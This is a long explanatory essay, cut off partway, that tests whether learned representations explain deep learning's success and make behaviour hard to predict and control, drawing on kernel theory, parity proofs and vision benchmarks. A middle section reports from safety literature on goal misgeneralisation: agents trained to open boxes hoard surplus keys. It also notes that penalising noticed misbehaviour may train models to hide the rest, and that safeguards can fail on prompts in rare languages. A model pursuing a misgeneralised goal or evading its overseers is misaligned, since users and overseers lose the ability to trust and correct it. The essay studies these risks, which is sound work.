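# Does representation learning explain the success of deep learning, and does it make behaviour unpredictable?

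## Deep learning, learned representations and the argument to be tested

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training uses many examples to adjust these numbers in small steps until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. Most of the progress in image recognition, speech recognition and language processing since the early 2010s has come from deep learning. Chatbots, coding assistants, image generators and programs that predict the shapes of proteins all use it.

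In earlier machine learning, people decided what a program should measure, and an algorithm learned how much weight to give each measurement. Engineers building a program to recognise faces, for example, might have it measure the direction of edges in a photograph or the contrast between neighbouring regions. A deep network takes in the raw pixels and learns both the measurements and their weights during training. Many researchers think this is why deep learning has succeeded. Some also infer that the resulting systems must be hard to predict and control, because no person chose what the network measures.

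### A network small enough to work through by hand

An image with only two pixels, each either dark (0) or bright (1), gives about the smallest possible case of finding an edge. A program should output 1 when the pixels differ and 0 when they match. A linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a number, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold, cannot do this. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) explain in a review for *Nature* that linear classifiers can only divide the space of inputs with a flat boundary. The four possible images can be plotted as the corners of a square. The two that contain an edge are diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line separates them from the other two.

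An extra layer solves the problem. A unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a set of units that work side by side on the same inputs. The network here has two layers: a hidden layer with two units, A and B, and an output layer with a single unit that takes a weighted sum and stops there. (Units normally also add a constant, the bias, which this example leaves out.)

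Suppose A starts with a weight of 1 on the left pixel and −0.5 on the right, B starts with −0.5 and 1, and the output unit gives each a weight of 0.5. When the network receives an image with the left pixel bright and the right one dark, A's total is 1, so it passes on 1. B's total is −0.5, so it passes on 0. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, but the right answer is 1.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong an output is. Half the squared error will do here: ½ × (0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. The gradient lists, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation finds it by starting at the output and multiplying rates of change on the way back. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The output changes with its weight on A at a rate equal to A's value, 1, so the gradient for that weight is −0.5.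 For A's weight on the left pixel, the chain is one link longer: −0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.25. A gradient step then moves each weight a little in the direction opposite to its gradient. With a step size of 0.2, the result is this:

| Weight | Before | Gradient | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel to A | 1 | −0.25 | 1.05 |
| Right pixel to A | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to output | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| All three weights of B | −0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0 | no change |

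The output for the same image is now 0.63 and the loss has dropped to about 0.07. The next image has both pixels bright, and the right answer is 0. The network outputs 0.58, and a second step moves A's two weights from 1.05 and −0.5 to about 0.98 and −0.57, closer to equal size with opposite signs. Repeating this over all four images shrinks the average loss. One set of weights that would bring it to zero is 1 and −1 for A, −1 and 1 for B, and 1 and 1 for the output unit. With these weights, A responds when the left pixel is brighter and B responds when the right pixel is brighter, though nobody programmed either rule.

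Real training differs from the two-pixel example mainly in size. LeCun and colleagues wrote of hundreds of millions of weights in 2015, and current language models have billions or trillions. The weights start at random values, and the algorithm averages the gradient over a small batch of examples before each step, which is called stochastic gradient descent. Larger networks have the same mathematical form as the two-pixel network, which is W₂g(W₁x), where x is the input, each W is a table of weights and g is the non-linear function. In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Dan Hendrycks writes a network with two hidden layers as W₃g(W₂g(W₁x)).

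### Representations, features and generalisation

A representation is the pattern of internal values by which a network encodes an input at a given layer. In the finished two-pixel network, the hidden layer encodes the left-bright image as (1, 0), the right-bright image as (0, 1), and both even images, dark and bright, as (0, 0). This encoding discards overall brightness and keeps the edge, which makes the output trivial to compute.

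A feature is one property of the input that a representation makes available to later computation, here "left brighter than right". In large networks a feature need not correspond to a single unit. A designed feature is one that people specify before training. For example, an engineer could have written "the absolute difference between the pixels" into the program so that the network didn't have to learn it. Feature learning is the data-driven change in a network's internal features during training.

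The opposite is a fixed-feature method, which trains only the weights on features that never change. If we freeze A and B at their starting weights, the two-pixel network becomes a fixed-feature method and can no longer do the task. The frozen hidden layer encodes the all-bright image as (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the codes for the two edge images, and no weighting of A and B can separate a midpoint from both ends. A different or larger set of frozen units could succeed. Kernel methods, which compare inputs using a similarity formula that people choose in advance, amount to using a very large set of fixed features.

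Generalisation is performance or behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data. Developers usually measure it on a test set, which consists of examples held back from training that tend to come from the same source as the training examples. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data rarely or never contained. For the two-pixel network, an image with a grey pixel would be out-of-distribution, because the training images had only dark and bright pixels.

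Most large models first go through pretraining, which is broad training on a great deal of data, and then fine-tuning, which is shorter training for a particular purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes pretraining runs that last weeks or months and use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In pretraining, a language model typically predicts the next word of text. Fine-tuning may use further examples from one field, such as radiological images, or reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from human judgements of quality or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly.

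### The architectures in use

A network's architecture is the arrangement of its units and connections, which developers choose before training. It is one source of inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. How much of deep learning's success architecture explains is a separate question.

In a fully connected network, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. A convolutional network limits each unit to a small patch of the image and gives the same weights to all units that detect the same pattern, in effect applying one detector across the whole image. LeCun and colleagues explain that this design suits images because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together and a motif that appears in one part of an image can appear in any other.

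Several kinds of network can process sequences. A recurrent network takes in one item at a time and carries forward a list of values, its state, according to a rule of the form h_t = f(Wh_{t−1} + Ux_t), where x_t is the new item and h_{t−1} the old state. A state-space network removes the non-linear function from that rule, leaving h_t = Ah_{t−1} + Bx_t, which lets the hardware process a long sequence in parallel during training. Recent versions also let A and B vary with the input. A transformer uses an operation called attention instead of a running state. Attention computes a relevance score between each position in the sequence and the others (in most language models, only the earlier ones), converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values at those positions. This gives direct access to distant items, but the computation required grows with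 the square of the sequence's length.

Graph networks work on objects joined by links, such as atoms joined by bonds, and update each object's values from those of its neighbours. A mixture of experts replaces one layer with many parallel sub-networks and a small router that selects a few of them for each input, so the model can hold far more weights than it uses on any single word. Designers combine mixtures of experts with other architectures, most often the transformer.

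| Architecture | Assumption about the data | Typical uses in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Almost none: any input may combine with any other | Blocks inside transformers; small control and prediction tasks |
| Convolutional | Nearby values belong together, and a pattern means the same wherever it appears | Cameras and phones, medical scans, parts of some image generators |
| Recurrent | Items come in order, and a summary of fixed size can carry the past | Live speech recognition on small devices, sensor readings, river-flow forecasts |
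| Transformer | Any item may bear on any other, whatever the distance | Nearly all leading language models; also images, speech and proteins |
| Graph | Objects and their links matter; the order in which they are listed does not | Molecules and materials, road traffic, some weather models |
| State-space | The past fits into a fixed-size state with a simple update rule | Language models that alternate these layers with attention; long audio and DNA sequences |
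| Mixture of experts | Different inputs call for different parts of the network | Many of the largest language models, including DeepSeek's |

Diffusion, the technique behind many image and video generators, is a way of training and generating, though it is often listed alongside architectures. Developers add random noise to a training image and train a network to estimate the noise. To produce a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time. Early image generators mostly used a convolutional network for this, and many newer systems use a transformer.

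### The account from 2012 to 2015

Neural networks were out of favour in the late 1990s. LeCun and colleagues recall a common belief that no one could train a useful multi-stage feature extractor without building in a lot of prior knowledge. Interest returned around 2006, and the success that followed needed an explanation.

Bengio, Courville and Vincent's review *Representation Learning* (2012) gave the fullest early statement of the argument for learned representations. They argued that a machine-learning method's performance depends heavily on how its data are represented, which is why practitioners spent so much effort designing features. They saw that effort as a sign of weakness in the algorithms and proposed representation learning instead, which they defined as "learning representations of the data that make it easier to extract useful information" for a later predictor. A good representation,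 they hypothesised, separates the underlying causes of variation in the data. In a photograph, those might be the object, its pose and the light falling on it, which raw pixel values mix together.

They also argued that fixed features should fall short. A kernel method with a standard similarity formula assumes that similar inputs have similar answers, and it uses a kind of interpolation between training examples. This works when the function to be learned is smooth. But if several factors interact, the number of ups and downs in the function can grow exponentially with the number of factors, and a method that relies on smoothness alone needs training examples for each up and down.

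Learned representations can avoid this by using what the three authors call distributed codes. Ten templates, of which exactly one matches any given input, can distinguish ten kinds of input, whereas ten yes-or-no features that can occur in any combination can distinguish up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The network also learns each feature's weights from every example in which the feature occurs, including examples that otherwise look nothing alike. Depth adds to this advantage because later layers can reuse the features of earlier ones in many combinations.

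Representation learning still relies on assumptions. Bengio, Courville and Vincent list ten general assumptions about the world that could help a learner, including that causes form a hierarchy and that different tasks share some of their causes. They also don't rule out kernels, and they point out that using a kernel method on top of a learned representation is equivalent to learning the kernel.

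Their evidence came from several fields. In speech recognition, a deep network cut the word error rate on one benchmark from 27.4% to 18.5%, using the same 309 hours of training speech as the older method. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best error rate fell from 26.1% to 15.3%. A neural language model lowered a speech system's word error rate on *Wall Street Journal* text from 17.2% to 14.4%. Representation-learning methods also won two 2011 competitions in transfer learning, where a system has to apply what it learned from one task to another.

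The 2015 review by LeCun and colleagues gave this argument its best-known form, using an example from vision. A Samoyed is a white dog that looks much like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have hardly any pixel values in common, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same snow may match closely. A classifier therefore needs features that respond to the small differences between the animals and ignore the large differences in pose and background. Engineers could design such features by hand, but this takes considerable skill and knowledge of the field. Generic features, such as those of a standard kernel, do not let the learner generalise well far from its training examples. A general-purpose procedure can avoid these problems by learning good features automatically. LeCun and colleagues call this "the key advantage of deep learning".

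They describe layers of representation that each build on the one before. The first layer of an image network typically detects edges, the second finds arrangements of edges, and further layers assemble parts of objects and then objects. The same review also credits deep learning with advances in speech and language, and with beating other machine-learning techniques at predicting the activity of possible drug molecules, analysing particle-accelerator data and reconstructing brain circuits. They expect the method to take advantage of more data and computing power easily, because it needs so little engineering by hand.

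### Six premises

The account so far concerns success. Add a claim about what nobody specified, and it becomes an argument about safety as well. In its full form the argument has six premises:

1. Deep networks learn their representations from data.
2. This is why they beat methods with designed features.
3. The same cause operates in vision, speech, language and science.
4. Neither the designer nor the training data settles which representation a network learns.
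5. Behaviour on new kinds of input is therefore hard to predict.
6. It is therefore also hard to control.

The two-pixel network illustrates premise 4. Weights of 1 and −1 for A, and −1 and 1 for B, give the right answer on all four training images. So do weights of 1 and −3 for A, and −3 and 1 for B. The training data give no reason to prefer either set, and a training run that starts at the second has no error to move it away. But given an image whose left pixel is bright and whose right pixel is half-grey, at 0.5, the first network outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 0. Someone who knew only the training data and the perfect score would have had no basis for predicting either output.

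Each "therefore" depends on a further assumption. Someone could accept that the data do not determine the representation and still reject premise 5, because the alternatives that real training reaches might all produce similar behaviour in practice. Someone could also accept premise 5 and reject premise 6, because engineers may be able to correct a behaviour once they see it, even if they did not predict it. The success half of the argument is separate from the safety half. Premise 2 is a claim about causes, so it could be false (if scale or architecture explained most of the success) while premises 4 to 6 remained true.

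### Who argues in this way

The argument is a reconstruction that draws on several works. The 2012 and 2015 reviews support the first three premises. Support for the rest comes from writing on AI safety, where the reasoning often relies on claims about goals and capabilities and mentions representations only briefly.

Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* states the success half of the argument plainly. It says that older algorithms use features people picked, while deep networks learn their own, and that performance depends directly on the quality of the representation, so "the key to DL [deep learning] is learning good representations". The safety half appears in another chapter, which makes the same point as premise 4 but applies it to goals instead of representations. Training a model to solve mazes might produce one that follows a simple trick, such as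 keeping a hand on the right-hand wall, or one that contains a general procedure for finding routes. In the second case the model has something like an objective of its own. We can only be sure that this objective led to good results in training, where "there might be many different goals that would all work well".

The chapter concludes that AI systems can develop new capabilities that are "difficult to predict and control", which covers premises 5 and 6. It connects the two premises by saying that a system is difficult to make safe when no one knows what it will be able to do. The online summary of the chapter, *Single Agent Safety*, adds that such systems lack transparency about how they reach decisions, and warns that they "can prove difficult to control adequately".

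Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, come closest to joining the two halves of the argument. They discuss future systems that could match or surpass people across a wide range of mental work. They expect the behaviour of these systems to be increasingly "determined by how they generalize to novel situations" as the systems come to need fewer examples. They think a model generalises beyond its fine-tuning data because it has learned "robust high-level representations". Their example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that then followed them in French as well. They argue that if capabilities carry over in this way, the goals a system learns probably will too. Those goals come from an optimisation algorithm that selects for low training loss, not directly from developers, and the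 algorithm's inductive biases may favour simple goals over desirable ones.

These three authors worry most about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralisation. In one toy environment, agents earned reward by opening boxes with keys, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents skilfully collected far more than they needed to open the boxes. Standard improvements might not help with this type of failure, because a system with a better model of the world but the same mistaken objective will plan more effectively to achieve that objective.

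So Ngo and colleagues think behaviour on new inputs is at least partly predictable. Their rule of thumb is that systems will tend to learn the goals that were most consistently correlated with reward. They support premise 6 partly by arguing that present networks are "effectively black boxes", so nobody can formally prove that the networks will behave as intended. They also argue that penalising the misbehaviour supervisors notice may reinforce the misbehaviour they miss. They describe some of this reasoning as conjecture that comes before any formal theory.

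The *International AI Safety Report* gives the most cautious version of the argument. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote both reviews that established the claim about deep learning's success. Bengio, Clare and colleagues accept premise 1 outright and describe features as patterns that the model discovers and no person codes by hand. On premise 2, they say that deep learning has proved very effective, and they separately credit the transformer architecture with gains in translation, language, image and speech recognition. They write that developers "cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train new models". They attribute this to training objectives that capture only part of what developers want, and to safety measures that may not extend to every input. For instance, a safeguard can fail when someone writes to the model in a language that was rare in its training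 data.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues treat representations as an obstacle to explanation because a model spreads information so widely across its units that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Engineers therefore cannot offer the numerical assurances that mature safety-critical industries often have to provide. "Hard to control" in this sense means that no one can reliably estimate the chance of a specific harmful behaviour. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the behaviour will escape control. Bengio and colleagues also caution that misbehaviour in experiments may not carry over to real use.

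## Learned features compared with fixed features

Premise 2 is that deep networks beat methods with designed features because they learn their own representations. This is hard to test on real systems because a modern network differs from an older program in size, training data and architecture as well as in its features. Theorists have studied more controlled cases, in which they pick a family of tasks, prove how many features any fixed-feature method would need, and then ask whether a network can learn the same tasks more efficiently.

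### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel

A fixed-feature method computes f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_pφ_p(x), where the φs are the fixed features, together called a feature map, and the ws are the weights. For a yes-or-no question, the sign of f(x) gives the answer.

A kernel method measures the similarity between two inputs with a formula called a kernel, which corresponds to a feature map: K(x, x′) = φ₁(x)φ₁(x′) + … + φ_p(x)φ_p(x′). The method predicts the answer for a new input from a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training examples. It only needs to compute K, so the feature map can have infinitely many features.

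Every neural network comes with a kernel of its own. Write θ for the list of all the network's weights and θ₀ for their starting values. As long as θ stays close to θ₀, a first-order expansion approximates the network's output:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output for x, not of the loss. Its entries depend on the input but stay the same while θ changes, so they are fixed features, one for each weight. They define the neural tangent kernel.

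The two-pixel network has six weights and therefore six tangent features. At its original starting weights they take these values:

| Image | A's weights (left, right) | B's weights (left, right) | Output weights (on A, on B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left bright | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Right bright | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| Both bright | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both dark | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

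The last column alone is the frozen hidden layer, which could not do the task, but all six features together can. Adding 0.5 to each output weight and subtracting 1 from both A's right-pixel weight and B's left-pixel weight makes the expansion output the correct answers, 1, 1, 0 and 0. So the failure of one set of fixed features proves little, and a convincing result has to cover every possible feature map of a given size.

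### Lazy and rich training

The expansion is only accurate near the starting weights, so it matters how far training moves them. In a very wide network, many tiny weight changes can add up to the required change in output. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, explain that gradient descent barely changes the early layers of such a network, so leaving them at their random starting values would make little difference. Researchers call this the lazy regime, or the kernel regime, because the trained network behaves like its tangent kernel. In the rich regime, the weights move far enough to change the features.

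Which regime applies depends on how the network is scaled as well as on its width. Multiplying a network's output by 100 makes training lazier, because a weight change one hundredth as large then has the same effect. Some rules for scaling the starting weights and step sizes keep the features changing however wide the network gets.

Theory describes the lazy regime far better than the rich regime. A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in infinitely many ways, and lazy training selects the solution closest to the starting weights. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues write in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) that nothing comparable exists for the rich regime. They think this regime drives modern deep learning and call the theoretical understanding of it "strikingly limited".

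### Parities and staircases

The two-pixel edge task is the smallest example of a parity. If we write a bright pixel as +1 and a dark one as −1, the product x₁x₂ is −1 exactly when the pixels differ. In general, the parity of a set of bits is their product. Suppose an input has 100 bits, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the target is the parity of some 5 of them. The 5 are not known in advance, so there are C(100,5) = (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 75,287,520 candidate sets.

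Any two of these parities have zero correlation, because multiplying them gives another parity, which averages to zero. Geometrically, they are like 75 million directions that are all at right angles to one another. A linear predictor with p fixed features can only reach functions in a space of p dimensions, so it needs 75,287,520 features to reproduce every candidate. Approximation hardly helps. Averaged over the candidates, the squared error of the best linear prediction is at least 1 − p/75,287,520, where always answering 0 would score 1. With a million features, the average error is still at least 0.987. (A predictor that only has to get the sign right might manage with fewer features.)

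Five hidden units are enough to represent any one of these parities if each adds up the relevant bits and switches on at a different threshold, but such units are hard to find by gradient descent. When the starting weights are tiny, the gradient for a hidden unit's weight on a bit depends mainly on the correlation between the target and that bit. For a parity of five bits, this correlation is zero for every bit, including the relevant five. The target also has zero correlation with every product of two, three or four bits. Until a unit already depends on the right combination, the gradients for the relevant bits are therefore almost the same as those for the other 95.

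A staircase function such as y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is much easier to learn than the isolated parity x₁x₂x₃. At the start, y has a correlation of 1 with x₁ and 0 with every other single bit, so the first gradient steps raise the weights on x₁. Whether a hidden unit is active then depends partly on x₁, so the gradient for bit i comes to include the correlation between y and x₁xᵢ. That correlation is 1 for bit 2 and 0 for the rest, so the weights on x₂ grow next. Once units respond to x₁ and x₂ together, the weights on x₃ grow in the same way because of the last term. Finding the three bits one at a time means picking from 100, then 99, then 98 possibilities, or 297 in all, compared with 161,700 possible triples for the isolated parity.

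This difficulty affects any learner that relies on averages of limited precision, not only networks with tiny starting weights. Gradient descent is such a learner because a gradient is an average over examples. Theorists call these averages statistical queries. Because parities are uncorrelated with one another, an average that is accurate to within τ can single out at most about 1/τ² candidates. At a precision of 0.001 that is a million candidates per average, which makes finding a parity of 5 bits out of 100 laborious but feasible. For 50 bits out of 100 there are about 10²⁹ candidates, so the learner would need around 10²³ averages. The data still contain enough information to identify the parity, since an algorithm that treats the examples as a system of equations can find it from little more than 100 error-free examples.

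The same obstacle appears with inputs other than bit strings. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* shows that gradient-based methods generally struggle with targets that apply a periodic function, such as a sine wave, to a weighted sum of the inputs, even though a simple shallow network can represent them. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels*. Under certain conditions, gradient descent reaches a low error only if a related tangent kernel, which uses fixed features, can already do better than random guessing. Learned features can still improve greatly on the fixed ones.

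The initial signal for gradient descent can also come from the inputs. Karchmer and Malach note that parities become much easier for gradient descent to learn when the bits are unbalanced. Suppose each bit is +1 three times out of four, so its average is 0.5. The average product of the target with one of the five relevant bits is then 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, and with any other bit it is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. Gradient descent can detect this difference, although the function it must learn is the same.

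Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, find a similar dependence on the data. Deep linear networks have no non-linear function between layers, so they can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. Training still changes their features because the layers multiply one another, and the mathematics is simple enough to calculate how. In an infinitely wide network, a single gradient step from random weights adds one term to each layer's kernel. This term increases the similarity between inputs that should have similar answers, judging by the training data. Its size in layer ℓ is proportional to ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6, so it is 14 times as large in the third layer as in the first.

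Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, is then fit to the features from before and after the step. The new features can give a lower error when the inputs vary strongly along one direction and the target depends on that direction strongly enough to be detectable above the noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, or the target is unrelated to the dominant direction, no choice of step size or layer gives a lower error than well-tuned ridge regression on the original features.

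### A result for every input distribution

These examples don't rule out that learned features outperform fixed ones only when the inputs come from a convenient distribution. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026) posed this as an open problem at the Conference on Learning Theory, in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* They asked whether a linear model can also learn any class of functions that gradient descent on a reasonably ordinary network can learn under every input distribution.

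Karchmer and Malach proved that if gradient descent on small batches learns a class of functions under every distribution, then most functions in the class are close to a weighted sum of random features. The number of features required grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of training steps and weights.

Two papers from autumn 2026, however, support an advantage for learned features over fixed ones. In September, *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) described a class that an algorithm based on statistical queries can learn under every distribution, but that no feature map of polynomial size can represent. The algorithm was specialised and did not train a neural network. In October, *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proved that a two-layer network can learn the same class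 by a gradient-based method.

Each function in this class takes m³ bits, split into m blocks of m² bits. With m = 10, for instance, the input has ten blocks of 100 bits each. Every block has a hidden rule requiring certain bits to be 1 and certain others to be 0. The output is +1 if at least one block satisfies its rule and −1 otherwise.

Barzilai's network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit takes input from a single block. Training has two stages:

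1. The algorithm takes one gradient step on the hidden layer. It uses only the sign of the gradient, so each weight goes up by 1, goes down by 1 or stays put. To compute this step, the algorithm adds random noise to each unit's bias, separately for every example.
2. The algorithm freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights by stochastic gradient descent. This is a fixed-feature method, except that a step of training has just produced the features.

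The noise in the first stage is useful because it makes a small share of the hidden units active on only a few examples, all with the answer +1. Suppose a block has four bits, and the rule is that the first must be 1 and the third must be 0. Suppose one unit was active only on 1001 and 1100, which both satisfy the rule. The network receives each bit together with its opposite, so it has separate weights for "first bit is 1" and "first bit is 0". The gradient step raises the unit's weight on every condition that held in at least one of the two examples. The only conditions that held in neither are "first bit is 0" and "third bit is 1", which are the two ways to break the rule. After the step, the unit counts how many of these two conditions a new input meets, because its total drops by about 1 for each.

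If the examples were less varied, some irrelevant conditions would remain in the count. The second stage can correct for this by combining many counters with different random starting weights. Most of the proof shows that enough suitable counters exist under any input distribution.

Barzilai shows that the training time is at most exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))), where ε is the permitted error rate and O( ) hides a constant factor. Any feature map that lets a linear predictor represent the whole class needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0. Because m grows faster than m^(2/3) log² m, the number of fixed features eventually exceeds any fixed power of the network's training time as m increases. This answers the open problem of Feldman and colleagues by showing that a network can keep its advantage over exact linear representation under every input distribution.

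According to Barzilai, all earlier proofs that learned features have a computational advantage, including those for staircases, assumed a particular distribution. Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, had described a result as distribution-free. They proved that networks could learn a certain class of functions without assumptions about the inputs, and that for some of these functions, a network could have much lower test error than any kernel method given the same number of examples. Barzilai nevertheless counts this result among the distribution-specific comparisons.

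The new theorem settles a question of principle but doesn't estimate the advantage in any network someone could train. Even if we set every hidden constant to 1 and allow a 10% error rate, the guaranteed training time falls below the required number of features only when m reaches about 330 million, and the constants in the proof are much larger than 1.

The class of functions was also convenient for theory, and the network's wiring matches it. Each hidden unit is connected to the bits of one block, so the designer has already built the grouping of bits into the network. The single sign-based step with added noise is unusual too, and Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent could achieve something similar. The preprint is only days old, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

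The comparison also holds the two sides to different standards. The network may make errors on a share ε of inputs, while the lower bound applies to linear predictors that represent every function in the class without error. A fixed-feature method allowed the same errors might need far fewer features. Karchmer and Malach's theorem makes this plausible, though it covers a somewhat different training procedure. The theorem is compatible with Barzilai's lower bound because it concerns approximating most functions in a class, rather than representing all of them exactly.

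### Measuring the advantage in trained networks

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, measure how large the advantage is with realistic amounts of data. They train a network on a given number of examples, fit the network's own tangent kernel to the same examples, and subtract the network's test error from the kernel's. They call the difference the "feature learning gap". The kernel comes from the same architecture, but its features cannot change, so a large positive gap means that the network learned more useful features than it started with.

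One of their targets was a staircase function that depends on only 8 of its 30 input bits. Its eight terms range from a single bit to a product of seven, and can be ordered so that each introduces one new bit. With small training sets, the network and the kernel did about equally badly. At around 1,000 examples, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the kernel's. Göring and colleagues saw a similar gap open for polynomials that depend on 3 hidden directions in a 20-dimensional space.

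They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The kernel performed comparably to the network with up to about 10,000 training examples, a fifth of the full set.

Göring and colleagues explain the contrast by how well each kernel suits its task. A kernel has a built-in ranking of patterns, and it needs few examples to learn those ranked high but many more to learn those ranked low. The tangent kernel of a convolutional network ranks smooth, local patterns high, and the labels of photographs depend largely on such patterns, so much of the useful structure is present before training starts. The kernel of a fully connected network ranks the staircase's longer products low, so it would need far more data to learn them.

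### How much features change and how useful they are

Many theories of feature learning measure how much a network's internal features change during training. If feature learning makes networks generalise, one might expect networks whose features change more to generalise better. Göring and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the labels among the training examples. Networks can memorise shuffled labels, but they learn nothing from them that carries over to new examples.

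On CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels as with true ones. Another measure is the number of the last hidden layer's strongest features needed to account for 95% of the network's output. It did not distinguish true from shuffled labels on either the photographs or the staircase function.

There were some exceptions. On the staircase function, the tangent kernel did change more with true labels once the training set reached about 3,000 examples. But when Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, this difference disappeared and the test error hardly changed. They also looked at how a layer divides its dimensions among features, and found that with 20,000 examples and true labels, the first layer devoted a few dimensions to important features and left most near zero. This pattern did not appear with shuffled labels. It faded in deeper layers,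 and checking for it requires knowing which input bits matter.

The last-layer measure did track test error closely when Göring and colleagues used it to compare the features with the true target function instead of the network's own output. So generalisation depends on how well the features fit the task. A network can reorganise its features thoroughly to memorise noise, and it can generalise well with little change if its starting features already suit the problem.

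The feature learning gap is better evidence about causes than any measure of how much features change, because it compares a network with a version of itself whose features stay fixed. On the staircase function, the ability to change features accounts for nearly all of the network's advantage beyond 1,000 examples. On photographs, it makes little difference to the error until there are about 10,000 examples. Feature learning causes good generalisation on some tasks and with some amounts of data, but not always, since training on shuffled labels changes features just as readily and produces no generalisation.

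Even the strongest of these results is less informative about designed features than about fixed ones, because the lower bounds apply to feature maps that someone has to choose before knowing which function in the class is the target. An engineer who knew the staircase function's eight terms could supply them as features, and a linear method would then need only a handful of examples. The features that specialists built for images and speech fall between these two cases, since their designers knew a lot about the field but could not write down the function they wanted.

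## What learned features replaced in vision, speech and language

The claim that learned features explain deep learning's success in every field (premises 2 and 3) arose in vision, speech and language, where specialists had spent decades designing features by hand. In each field, learned features replaced the hand-designed processing stages one at a time, and a few of those stages are still in use.

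### Designed image features and AlexNet

In the 2000s, the standard hand-designed image features were SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histograms of oriented gradients). Both summarise the directions in which brightness changes. In simplified form, SIFT takes a patch of 16 by 16 pixels and compares the neighbours of each pixel. If brightness rises by 30 from left to right and by 40 from bottom to top, the change has a strength of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and points 53° above the horizontal. SIFT then adds 50 to a total for directions between 45° and 90°. It keeps eight such totals for each of 16 squares within the patch, so it describes the patch with 128 numbers. HOG computes similar totals over a regular grid.

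Adding a constant to every pixel leaves these numbers unchanged, and shifting an edge by one pixel barely affects them. The designers had removed by hand some of the variation that a classifier needs to ignore. A recognition system then pooled thousands of these lists into one description of the image and trained a linear classifier on it. The pooling often relied on clusters that an algorithm had found in the training photographs, so even these systems learned something from data before training the classifier.

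In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton replaced both the descriptors and the pooling with a convolutional network that took in pixels. The network, now known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights and learned from about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest with an error of 15.3%, the figure Bengio, Courville and Vincent cite. This is the top-5 error, the share of test images for which none of a system's five best guesses is the right category. The runner-up, which used SIFT and other designed features, had an error of 26.2%.

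The contest entries differed in more than their features. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, and two of them had first trained on additional ImageNet photographs. A single network had a top-5 error of about 18%, so averaging and extra data account for roughly 3 points of the 11-point gap. The other 8 could come from learned features, but also from the convolutional architecture, the network's size or new training techniques such as dropout, which sets a random half of a layer's values to zero at each step.

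AlexNet's first layer learned to detect patches of colour and edges at various angles, which is close to what SIFT's designers had specified. If learned features explain the gain, most of the useful ones must be in later layers.

### Frozen features on new tasks

A cleaner test keeps the classifier the same and changes only the features. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained their own copy of AlexNet on ImageNet and then froze it. They ran images from other collections through the network, recorded the values in one of its last hidden layers, and trained only a linear classifier on those values. Researchers call such a classifier a linear probe. (A probe is any simple model trained to read a property off a network's internal values.)

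When a linear probe performs well on a frozen representation, that is strong evidence that the network has learned useful features. A linear layer cannot build new non-linear features, so the features behind the probe's correct answers must already be in the representation.

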